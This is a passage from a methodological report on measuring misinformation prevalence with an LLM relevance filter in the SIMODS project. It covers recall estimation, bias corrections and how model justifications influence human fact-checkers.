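| Qwen 2.5 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task description | 70.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, task description and ten examples | 60.6 | 77.0 |

Translating posts into English helped most where the model or prompt performed poorly. It did not improve the best setups, and the highest score in the original languages was slightly above the highest score in English. So a team whose filter does poorly in one language has reason to try another model or prompt as well as translation.

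Telling the model to translate into English itself before answering had less predictable effects. Compared with a plain task description, it raised Mistral Large's score from 74.2 to 82.0 but lowered Command R+'s from 83.2 to 65.9. Worked examples also had mixed effects. They raised the larger Qwen model's score from 66.3 to 81.7 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 70.9 to 47.8, barely better than labelling everything irrelevant.

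The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning can replace translation. Reasoning raised the small models' average from 59.7 with a bare question to 74.1, but a description of the task alone raised it to 72.3. Most of the gain was therefore available without reasoning, and the SIMODS prompt already describes its task at length.

Translating posts can remove a clue about which country they concern, which is a disadvantage for a project limited to a particular region. "The government wants to raise the retirement age" almost certainly concerns Poland if the post is in Polish. In English, it could concern any country, so a model that gives more weight to Europe has no basis for doing so. A team that translates its posts should state the original language in the prompt. Translation can also obscure sarcasm or make an idiom meaningless. A literal translation of "je suis vacciné" would make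 the post about love look more like a health post than the original did.

### Testing each language separately

The most direct test is to have fact-checkers label a random sample of posts in each language, including posts that the filter discarded. Detecting a modest difference takes many labelled posts. For example, if the filter is right on 90% of French posts and 85% of Polish ones, a team would need about 700 in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

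Even a well-measured gap wouldn't show whether the model handles Polish worse, since the Polish posts might be harder to label or the Polish fact-checkers stricter. To separate these causes, the team could have a person translate 300 Polish posts into English, add a note that the originals were in Polish, and run both versions through the filter. Because the content is the same, any change in label must come from the language or from ordinary variation between runs. Running the original posts a second time would measure that variation.

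Suppose translating 300 Polish posts into English changes 30 of their labels, and fact-checkers side with the English version on 24 of them and the Polish version on 6. The filter would then be right on 18 more posts in English, a gain of 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model is less accurate on Polish posts, because if the two versions were equally likely to be right, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tries. If the split were 15 to 15, translation would not be worth its cost, even though it had changed one label in ten.

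For geographic errors, the team can change the test by adding the country to the prompt and leaving the post in its original language. If the label of the hospital post changes from RELEVANT to IRRELEVANT once the prompt mentions Mexico, the error came from the missing location rather than a misreading of the complaint. If the label stays RELEVANT even though the prompt gives the location, the rule on places outside Europe is too loose to exclude the post.

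## How many relevant posts are thrown away, and what does that do to the results?

The SIMODS team can count the posts that GPT-4o-mini wrongly kept, because fact-checkers marked them Irrelevant. The team can't count the relevant posts that the model discarded, because nobody checked them, and the annotated dataset would look much the same whether there were fifty or fifty thousand.

This imbalance can also make a filter worse over time. Fact-checkers complain about the insurance adverts and football scores that get through, so the team tightens the prompt. They don't complain about the relevant posts it discards because they never see them. Each revision can raise precision and lower recall without anyone noticing, unless people read some of the discarded posts.

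### Reading a sample of the discarded posts

In the invented example of 20,000 posts, the filter discarded 9,500. Suppose a fact-checker reads a random 300 of the discarded posts and finds that 32 of them, or 10.7%, are relevant. The 95% interval runs from 7.7% to 14.7%. That would mean the filter missed about 1,010 relevant posts, with a plausible range of 730 to 1,390.

The filter kept 9,000 relevant posts and missed about 1,010, so its recall is 9,000 ÷ 10,010, or about 90%, with a range of roughly 87% to 93%. In practice the 9,000 is also an estimate, from the fact-checkers' reading of the kept posts. If they had read 500 kept posts, the estimate could be off by a few hundred either way, but this would change recall by less than half a percentage point. The sample of discarded posts matters much more, and reading 1,200 of them instead of 300 would narrow the range to about 88% to 91%.

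A random sample of discarded posts can contain no relevant ones even if the filter missed some. If a share *p* of the discarded posts were relevant, the chance of finding none among *n* random ones would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 posts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit on *p* as 3 ÷ n. So if a sample of 300 contains no relevant posts, the filter could still have missed about 95 among the 9,500 it discarded.

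Missing 95 relevant posts matters little when 9,000 are kept, but the same result is much less reassuring when relevant posts are rare. If only 200 of the 20,000 posts were relevant, the same filter would keep 180 of them and discard about 16,850 posts in total. A random sample of 300 discarded posts would probably contain no relevant ones. By the rule of three, the filter could still have missed up to about 170 relevant posts, so recall could be between 52% and 100%.

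Mistakes by the fact-checker also matter more in this sample, because most of the posts are irrelevant. Wrongly marking 2% of the irrelevant posts as relevant would add about 170 posts to the estimate of 1,010. A second person should therefore check every post that the fact-checker marks relevant.

SIMODS would also need to take views into account, because a random sample of 300 posts shows what share of posts the filter lost, but not what share of views. The team could sample the discarded posts by views, as it does with the kept ones, or read the 100 most-viewed discarded posts for each platform and language. The second option would take 2,400 readings, about a sixth of the 14,400 posts that fact-checkers received in the second wave, and would catch the lost posts that could change the results most.

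### What the losses do to prevalence

Losing relevant posts distorts measured prevalence only if the filter loses mis/disinformation at a different rate from other relevant posts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 relevant posts in the example are mis/disinformation, so true prevalence is 10%. If the filter keeps 800 of them and 8,200 of the other 9,000, fact-checkers who label every kept post correctly will measure a prevalence of 800 ÷ 9,000, or 8.9%.

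The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of false posts divided by the number of other relevant posts:

measured odds = true odds × (recall for false posts ÷ recall for other relevant posts)

The true odds here are 1,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.111. Recall is 80% for false posts and 91.1% for the others, so the measured odds are 0.111 × (0.80 ÷ 0.911) = 0.098, which is a prevalence of 8.9%. Overall recall doesn't appear in the formula, and the table shows that it is a poor guide to the bias.

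| False posts kept (of 1,000) | Other relevant posts kept (of 9,000) | Overall recall | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8,200 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 900 | 8,100 | 90% | 10.0% |
| 950 | 8,050 | 90% | 10.6% |
| 600 | 5,400 | 60% | 10.0% |
| 800 | 9,000 | 98% | 8.2% |

The filter that discards 40% of relevant posts still gives the correct prevalence of misinformation because it discards true and false posts at the same rate. The filter with 98% recall gives the least accurate estimate because all the relevant posts it discards are false.

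The filter's two kinds of error don't cancel out. Fact-checkers remove the irrelevant posts it wrongly kept, but the relevant posts it wrongly discarded stay missing. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. With 500 usable posts, the 95% interval around 8.9% would run from about 6.4% to 11.4%, which includes the true value. With 5,000, it would run from 8.1% to 9.7%, which excludes it.

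In SIMODS, discarding relevant posts could make measured prevalence too low or too high. The rule against promotion could remove false health adverts, and the model could miss false claims that appear only in an image. Both would lower measured prevalence. If the model instead discarded many ordinary opinion posts, the measure would be too high.

The odds formula also shows which SIMODS findings a biased filter could explain. In the second wave, prevalence was 25.0% on TikTok and 1.0% on LinkedIn, so the odds differ by a factor of 33. No plausible difference in recall could produce that gap. Between TikTok and Facebook (14.9%), the factor is 1.9. To explain that whole difference, the filter would have to, for example, keep false posts about half as often as other relevant posts on Facebook but equally often on TikTok. That is possible but unlikely.

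The rise on TikTok from about 20% to 25% between the two waves is easier to attribute to the filter, because the measured odds of a relevant post being false rose by a factor of only 1.33. If the filter had kept false posts three-quarters as often as other relevant posts in the first wave and equally often in the second, measured prevalence would have risen by that much with no real change. This could have happened even with the same prompt, because the mix of TikTok videos changed when the team gained better access to data.

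### Can a team check for bias without reading the discarded posts?

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared how well nine models recognise whether a Reddit comment expresses belief in a false claim, corrects it or does neither. They had collected 65,173 comments about three claims, such as one that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. To find examples of each kind, they gave GPT-4o the definitions and had it suggest comments. A human annotator confirmed or rejected the suggestions until 900 were confirmed, 100 of each kind per claim.

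GPT-4o might have suggested comments that are easy for language models to classify, which would inflate the models' scores in the comparison. To check this, Lee and colleagues ran one of the nine models, an older classifier called BART-MNLI, on the 900 selected comments and on 900 random comments from the rest of the collection. Its average confidence was 0.62 on the selected comments and 0.60 on the random ones, a statistically significant but very small difference (a Cohen's d of 0.13, where 0.2 is the usual threshold for a small effect). At least six of the seven models tested without extra training agreed on only 25.2% of the selected comments, so most were not easy cases. The researchers concluded that the pre-filtering had introduced no meaningful bias.

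This is reasonable evidence that the selected comments weren't unusually easy, although there is no agreement figure for the random comments. It doesn't show what GPT-4o missed, because nobody labelled the random comments. Models in the study had the most trouble detecting comments that express belief in a claim, which are often sarcastic or emotional and only imply the belief. If GPT-4o had the same weakness, the comments of this kind in the dataset would be the more explicit ones, and the confidence scores might barely change.

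The study didn't need to estimate how common each kind of comment was, so this gap has little effect on its main comparison, but it would be serious for a project measuring prevalence. SIMODS could compare its kept and discarded posts by length, views, topic or model confidence with almost no extra effort. A large difference would suggest where to look, but only reading the discarded posts would show whether they were relevant.

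### What the SIMODS uncertainty analysis covers

Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated how much three sources of error could change the SIMODS prevalence figures, first separately and then together.

The first source of uncertainty is sampling, since a different random draw of posts would give a slightly different result. The second is annotator error. The statisticians counted how often a second fact-checker's review changed the first one's labels, then applied the same rates at random, 500 times, to the posts that only one person had read. The third is the choice of keywords. The statisticians redrew the keyword list at random 500 times, and for each new list redrew the posts 500 times. The last row of the table combines all three sources in a million simulated results per language. All figures are percentages.

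| Source of error | French | Polish | Slovak | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17.5 (15.9–19.3) | 6.0 (5.0–7.2) | 7.6 (6.5–8.8) | 5.0 (4.0–6.2) |
| Annotator error | 19.7 (18.9–20.6) | 6.7 (6.2–7.2) | 8.2 (7.7–8.7) | 5.0 (4.2–5.8) |
| Keyword choice | 17.5 (13.9–21.2) | 5.9 (3.4–8.3) | 8.4 (4.5–16.7) | 5.1 (3.4–7.3) |
| All combined | 19.8 (16.7–23.1) | 6.6 (4.0–9.2) | 8.9 (5.5–16.3) | 5.0 (3.2–7.2) |

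Keyword choice widens the intervals most. For French TikTok videos, the interval grows from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9%. Annotator error mostly shifts the estimate rather than widening the interval. The French figure rises by 2.2 points because the first French fact-checker missed more false posts than they wrongly flagged.

The analysis probably still understates the uncertainty from keyword choice and annotator error. Redrawing the keywords requires knowing which keyword found each post, and the team had that information only for TikTok, YouTube and X. The keyword interval for Facebook (10.1–13.8%) is therefore almost the same as the sampling interval (10.2–13.9%), although Science Feedback describes searching Facebook with the same list of about 100 keywords. For Polish Facebook posts, the annotator-error interval runs from 9.0% to 9.0%, which implies that none of the labels that matter for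 prevalence changed in the roughly 100 posts with two readers. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%.

The language model filter appears in the paper's account of data collection but not among the sources of uncertainty. None of the three simulations could have included the filter's errors, because each one redraws or relabels posts that the filter had kept. If the filter discarded false posts more often than others, every interval in the table would be too low, however wide it is.

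### Adding the filter to the simulation

The team could make a rough estimate without reading any more posts by assuming a range for the missing number. Suppose the filter's recall for false posts was between 0.8 and 1.25 times its recall for other relevant posts, an arbitrary range that would cover the invented filter above. By the odds formula, the French figure of 17.5% would then be consistent with a true prevalence of 14.5% to 21.0%, a range nearly as wide as the interval for keyword choice. The Polish figure of 6.0% would be consistent with 4.9% to 7.4%.

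A sample of discarded posts would replace that assumption with data. The simulation would then work like this:

1. Fact-checkers label a sample of discarded posts from each platform and language, drawn by views and using the same nine categories as for the kept posts.
2. In each simulated run, the software redraws both the kept posts and the discarded ones at random, and applies the annotator-error rates to both.
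3. It scales each group up to the total views that the filter kept or discarded. The team knows both totals exactly, because it has view counts for every post it sent to the model.
4. It adds the two groups together, calculates prevalence and repeats the process.

In the 20,000-post example, suppose that 6 of the 32 relevant posts found among the 300 sampled discards are false. Scaling up to all 9,500 discarded posts gives an estimated 1,013 missed relevant posts, 190 of them false. Counting posts instead of views, the corrected prevalence is (800 + 190) ÷ (9,000 + 1,013), or 9.9%, close to the true 10%.

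But this estimate is based on only six false posts, so the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 90 to 410. That would put prevalence anywhere from 8.9% to 11.8%, before counting any other source of error. Measuring the bias can take a larger sample than measuring recall. The team could improve the estimate by sampling more of the discarded posts that are likely to be false and giving each of them less weight in the calculation.

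*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, carried a model's error rates through a simulation in this way. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 simulated runs drew new papers and new values for these two rates, then corrected the result. The final intervals therefore included the uncertainty from testing the model on only 164 pairs.

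### Correcting for known error rates

Labelling errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions, as Baumann and colleagues found, and statisticians have developed several ways to correct for them. The oldest comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The correction works backwards from the share of posts that a model marks relevant, using its recall and its false positive rate (the share of irrelevant posts it wrongly keeps):

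true share = (share marked relevant − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The invented filter marks 52.5% of posts relevant, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%. The estimated share of relevant posts is therefore (52.5 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15) = 50%, which matches the true share in the example. To correct the prevalence of mis/disinformation, the team would instead divide the measured odds by the ratio of the two recalls.

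The method is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If 2% of posts are relevant, the same filter marks 16.5% of all posts relevant, and the formula correctly returns 2%. But if the team had measured the false positive rate as 14% instead of 15%, the formula would return 3.3%. If they had measured it as 17%, the formula would return a negative number.

The formula also fails when the model misses almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies models that check the work of AI agents. If a checker catches about a fifth of all defects and reports a defect rate of 10%, the formula puts the true rate at 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms the checker raises. If it reports no defects, we learn almost nothing about the true rate. The paper presents these figures only as an illustration, because the one-in-five catch rate uses a different unit of measurement.

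The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for all posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this in its daily estimate of the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. Widely seen posts may be harder or easier to label than others, so Pinterest measures its model's error rates on posts drawn the same way as the daily sample. It usually reports uncorrected figures, and applies the formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. SIMODS tested its filter on 250 random posts, so even if it had published an error rate, that rate would have described ordinary posts better than viral ones.

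Corrected figures can still be very uncertain. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a small Llama model read nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force for signs of problems such as mental ill health. If the model found no evidence in a log, it stopped there, much like a relevance filter. It found signs of these problems more often than people did. After human review and statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that about one in five incidents involved signs of mental ill health, with considerable uncertainty. They consider such estimates defensible for a whole population but not for decisions about individuals. Similarly, a corrected prevalence figure would not return any particular discarded post to a fact-checker.

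### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Two newer methods don't require constant error rates. Both combine model labels for every post with human labels for some of them.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the simpler of the two. Suppose the model marks 52.5% of the 20,000 posts relevant, and the team then labels a random 400 posts, including both kept and discarded ones. The team marks 200 of the 400 relevant, and the model marks 210. The model's share is 2.5 points too high in this sample, so the team subtracts 2.5 points from 52.5% and estimates that 50% of all the posts are relevant.

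The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 50%, with a margin of about ±4.9 points. Adding the model's labels narrows the margin to about ±3.5 points, because the model and the people agree on most posts and only their disagreements add uncertainty. Without the model, the team would need about 800 human labels to get the same margin. But if relevant posts were rare, this filter's many false positives would make the simple version of the method less precise than the human labels alone. More recent versions give the model's labels less weight in such cases.

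Design-based supervised learning, from Naoki Egami and colleagues in the same year, lets a team read some kinds of post more often than others. It has four steps:

1. The team gives every post a known chance of human review, which must be above zero. For discarded posts, it might be 1 in 30.
2. People label the posts that the random draw selects.
3. A small statistical model learns from those labels to predict the human label for every post, using the language model's label and features such as length or platform.
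4. Each post receives a corrected value, and the team averages these values instead of the original labels.

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of review

The second part applies only to posts that people reviewed. Suppose a discarded post has a predicted 10% chance of being relevant. If nobody reviewed it, its value stays at 0.10. If a reviewer found it relevant, its value is 0.10 + 0.90 × 30 = 27.1, and if they found it irrelevant, 0.10 − 0.10 × 30 = −2.9. These values make no sense for a single post, but they average to the true share of relevant posts. If 10.7% of the discarded posts are relevant, the average is 0.107, even though the prediction was slightly too low.

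Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four collections of text, with labels from four models including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both methods came closer to the results from a full set of expert labels than a small set of expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference. On the misinformation collection, however, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone, whatever the number of labels, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

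These tests measured relationships between variables, so their results may not apply directly to simple shares like prevalence. They still give a project like SIMODS good reason to calculate its figures by more than one method and to collect at least several hundred labels.

Both methods also assume the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the second method to cases where two people label a sample and an expert decides the correct label for only part of it. Its simulations used 50,000 items with a true share of 42.6% and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. A sound 95% interval should contain the true share in about 95% of the runs.

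| Scenario | Error when using the model's scores alone | Intervals containing the true share, treating the two people's labels as correct | Intervals containing the true share, with Chew and Williams's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful people | +9.1 points | 81.7% | 94.9% |
| Realistic | −6.1 points | 57.0% | 95.1% |
| Weak model, unreliable people | −14.3 points | 43.4% | 93.8% |

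The correction solved the problem by using the expert's answers to estimate how often the other labels were wrong. Having two people label each item did not solve it, because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

SIMODS already has most of what this method needs for the kept posts, since a second fact-checker read a random fifth of them and the two agreed on final labels. The discarded posts are the obstacle, because no post could reach a fact-checker once the model had marked it IRRELEVANT. Chew and Williams stress that every kind of item, including those that look easy, must have some known chance of review, and that their method can't repair a process that gives some items no chance. The other methods have the same limitation, so no formula can correct for the filter until people have read some of what it discarded. The team could still do this for past waves if it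 kept the text and labels of those posts, although fact-checkers could no longer open posts that have since disappeared from their platforms.

### Weighting posts instead of deleting them

Pinterest's system avoids the problem by never deleting anything. Its safety models give each post a risk score, and the chance of drawing a post for review rises with both its views and its score:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

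The constant keeps every post's chance of being drawn above zero. Each drawn post then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so a low-risk post that is 50 times less likely to be drawn than a high-risk one counts 50 times as much. In production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues simulated worse risk scores, the margins of error grew by up to 63%, but the relative error of the estimates stayed within 0.3%. Unlike a poor filter that deletes posts, a poor model in this system makes the results less precise rather than wrong.

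A project like SIMODS could do something similar with its existing relevance labels by giving each discarded post a tenth of a kept post's chance of being drawn. In the 20,000-post example, ignoring views, a draw of 600 posts would include about 550 kept posts and 50 discarded ones. About five of the 50 would be relevant and one would be false, and each would count ten times in the estimate. On average, the estimate would equal the true prevalence of 10%.

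Reading a sample of the discarded posts would not be worthwhile for a single platform and country. It would remove a bias of 1.1 points, but because one false post can count ten times, the margin of error would grow by more than that, from about ±2.5 points to ±4.2. Sampling makes more sense for the project as a whole. Pooling all 24 combinations of platform and language would shrink the margin to about ±0.5 points without the sample and ±0.9 with it, but would not shrink a bias of 1.1 points in each combination. The team could reduce the extra noise by favouring discarded posts that are likely to be false when choosing which to read. GPT-4o-mini has already scored posts for falsity in another part of the project, and rough scores would be good enough for this.

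## What happens when reviewers see the label and the justification?

Fact-checkers can review the posts that a filter kept or discarded with or without seeing the model's label and justification. The justification might save time by pointing to the claim that matters, and it might expose mistakes when the reason doesn't fit the post. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, the main purpose of explanations in moderation is to help people judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. But a fluent justification could also persuade reviewers to accept a label they would otherwise have rejected.

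### Does it save time?

The best evidence on speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw no explanation for a third of the posts, the text of the rule the post supposedly broke for another third, and tags on the relevant words for the rest, such as "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The rule text had no effect on speed, but the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post on an average of 18.14 seconds, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on posts the researchers had deliberately paired with wrong explanations.

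At 1.34 seconds per post, the 14,400 posts that SIMODS fact-checkers received in the second wave would come to a little over five hours. The tags came from human annotators, because the best model available for the job was too unreliable (an F1 of 53%). A SIMODS justification falls somewhere between the two kinds of explanation, because it points to a claim in the post, as the tags do, but in prose that the moderator has to read.

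*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a similar test by Google in a live queue of user reports. A language model picked out the keywords behind its verdict, and the software highlighted them in the text. Compared with the previous two weeks, the same raters' recall rose by 9 points and their precision by 11, but review took about as long. Only raters who opted in took part, and each period covered roughly 500 items, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier items in the second period.

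Studies of labelling for research differ on whether showing people a model's labels saves time. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two people check a model's labels on 40 Polish texts, with 24 yes-or-no labels per text for emotions and tone. The two took about 50% longer when they later worked without the model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found no such saving in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. On the New York conversations about health and vaccines, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. The assisted groups probably spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions, which the other workers did not have to do.

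Correcting 24 answers that someone else has filled in is probably quicker than filling them in from scratch. A relevance label is a single answer, and most of the work is reading the post, so a relevance filter can save less time.

### Does it help reviewers catch mistakes?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people received difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model. Some of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but this finding is tentative because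 only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

Explanations did better in an experiment on law-school admission questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. Three of the four groups also saw something else.

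| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group that saw the model's explanations did best on every measure and was the only one to beat the model's own 60%. This is good evidence for the second hope, although each group had just 20 people and nobody worked without the model. Even so, more than half of the model's errors survived. Overall accuracy for this group follows from the two rates:

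accuracy = 89.2% × share the model gets right + 47.5% × share it gets wrong

If the model is right 60% of the time, this gives a reviewer accuracy of 72.5%. If the model were right 90% of the time and the two rates stayed the same, reviewer accuracy would be 85%, which is worse than the model alone. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 81%. The exact threshold is uncertain because real reviewers would probably trust a better model more, but explanations can help most on posts where the labels are often wrong.

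The benefit also depended on the task. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw the model's explanations found the right answer in only 16.2% of the cases where the model was wrong, the lowest rate of the four groups that had help, though the differences could be due to chance. In a third study, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the model's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. The explanation did not improve accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Relevance labelling is verbal, like the law-school questions, but a justification of one or two sentences gives the reviewer much less reasoning to check.

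Missed errors would matter most in a check of discarded posts. In the invented example of 20,000 posts, a fact-checker found 32 relevant posts in a sample of 300 discards, which gave an estimated recall of about 90% for the filter. If the fact-checker had read each post beside the label IRRELEVANT and a reason for it, and had caught only 47.5% of the errors, they would have found about 15 relevant posts, and the estimated recall would have been about 95%. Rejecting a wrong label is easier with two options than on a multiple-choice test, so the fact-checker might miss fewer errors than this, but any they missed would make the filter look better than it is.

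Two experiments come closer to moderation. The first, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), had 450 people report illegal posts on a mock social media site by choosing the German law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, much like a relevance label with its justification. A second group saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. When the researchers planted errors, the group with arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than the group with one suggestion. A single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was right. However, it didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those written without help.

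In the second study, *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the verdict of an earlier group of raters. With only that verdict, participants were right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. They were right 48.2% of the time when they also saw a strong model's prediction, and 60.9% when they instead saw short cues from a model trained to find evidence the earlier raters had missed. An ordinary justification defends a label the model has already chosen, so it may not draw attention to anything the reviewer has overlooked.

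### Reviewers drift towards the labels they see

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The table covers the New York conversations and compares people who worked alone with people who saw a model's suggestions.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
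| Share that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B's F1 against the human labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose because the workers' labels had moved towards them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't. In the last row, one theme became nearly five times as common, which shows how suggestions could distort a study of prevalence.

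These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and specialists may be harder to sway. The Snapchat moderators were no less accurate when they saw wrong explanations. The two annotators in the study by Langner and colleagues also agreed only slightly less with the model and with each other when they couldn't see the model's labels. But a test with two people and 40 texts is too small to rule out a sizeable effect, and the annotators had already seen the model's labels before the blind round, so they may have learned to label as it does. The team then used the faster method for another 160 texts. In the published scores, the model agreed with each annotator (0.82 and 0.80) slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.79), as one would expect if both had started from its labels.

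SIMODS fact-checkers know that the model labelled every post in their sample RELEVANT, even if nobody shows them its output, because only posts with that label pass the filter. This may make them more reluctant to choose Irrelevant themselves. The team needs to read discarded posts anyway to correct its prevalence figures, and mixing them in unmarked would remove the hint.

### Why agreement on 100 of 100 cases is weak evidence

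Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, built a system to help write Community Notes, the short corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. In one step, GPT-4.1 decides whether the evidence behind a note is relevant to the post. Three graduate students read 100 of these decisions alongside the model's reasoning and marked each as reliable or unreliable. A majority of the students accepted each of the 100. In a second test, on whether a note misrepresents its sources, a majority accepted 99. Wu and colleagues expected high agreement and reasonably call the relevance test a "sanity check".

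The students were deciding whether the model's answer was acceptable, which is easier than working out an answer themselves. Suppose that 80 of 100 posts are clear and 20 could reasonably go either way. A model labels the clear posts correctly and picks a side on the others. Reviewers who read its reasons might accept all 100 labels. Someone labelling the posts alone would match the model on the 80 clear posts and, if their other choices were unrelated to the model's, on about 10 of the borderline ones, for 90% agreement. A second model that took the opposite side on all 20 could also have all 100 labels accepted, although the two models disagree on a fifth of the posts. The test therefore can't show which model a team should use.

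The same paper also compares models' judgments with independent labels, the helpfulness ratings that X users had already given to 1,000 notes. GPT-4.1's accuracy, averaged over helpful and unhelpful notes, was 74%. Helpfulness is harder to judge than relevance, so the different method of checking can't explain the whole gap between the two results. Wu and colleagues also found that X users had often rated notes helpful when the evidence was irrelevant or didn't support them, and suggest that users reward fluent writing. Fluent reasoning from GPT-4.1 could have influenced the students in the same way.

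If the fact-checkers who approved the SIMODS prompt saw the model's labels and justifications, their approval is the same kind of weak evidence. Labelling the 250 test posts blind would take one person about four to eight hours, at a minute or two per post.

### Dividing the work between a person and a model

*When Hate Meets Facts* tests a workflow in which the first reviewer never sees the model's label. It uses 1,615 claims from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each claim needed one of three labels: worth checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual.

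1. An expert labels every claim.
2. Separately, the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B labels every claim three times, and the majority label counts.
3. If the expert and the model agree, the label stands.
4. If they disagree, or if the model gives three different labels, a second expert decides. This judge sees both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and can choose the third label instead.

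The judge had to settle 754 claims (47%), siding with the first expert on 589, with the model on 138 and with neither on 27.

The workflow needed 1,615 + 754 = 2,369 human labels. The researchers also had three experts label every claim and a fourth settle the 73 on which all three differed, which took 4,918 labels. The workflow therefore used about 52% fewer labels, although the claims that reach a judge probably take longer than average. Few projects have three people read everything. Two readers and a judge would need at least 3,230 labels, and the workflow would use at least 27% fewer than that. SIMODS already uses fewer readings per post than the workflow, about 1.2 against 1.5, because its second fact-checker reads only a fifth of each sample.

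The final labels matched the all-human ones with a kappa of 0.80, and the researchers conclude that the workflow reduced effort without reducing quality. But both sets included the first expert's labels, and the workflow left these unchanged for 1,450 of the 1,615 claims (90%). In the all-human set, all three experts agreed on 843 claims and two of the three agreed on another 699. If the first expert was in the majority on two-thirds of those 699, and matched the final label on a third of the remaining 73, that expert's labels alone would match the all-human set on about 82% of claims, a kappa of roughly 0.73. The model and the judge together may have added only about 0.07 to the kappa. A stricter test would compare the workflow's labels with those of experts who took no part in it.

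A model that agreed more often with the first expert would leave less for the judge to do, but it might also repeat the expert's mistakes. The researchers chose OLMo 2 from 24 combinations of model and prompt because it agreed most with the first expert, so their choice favored a light workload over catching errors. Its kappa with the expert was still only 0.37. A stronger model might be right in more of the disagreements. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, researchers reviewed 400 comments on which Google's model and its human raters disagreed, and sided with the raters on 48% and the model on 42%. The rest lacked enough context to decide.

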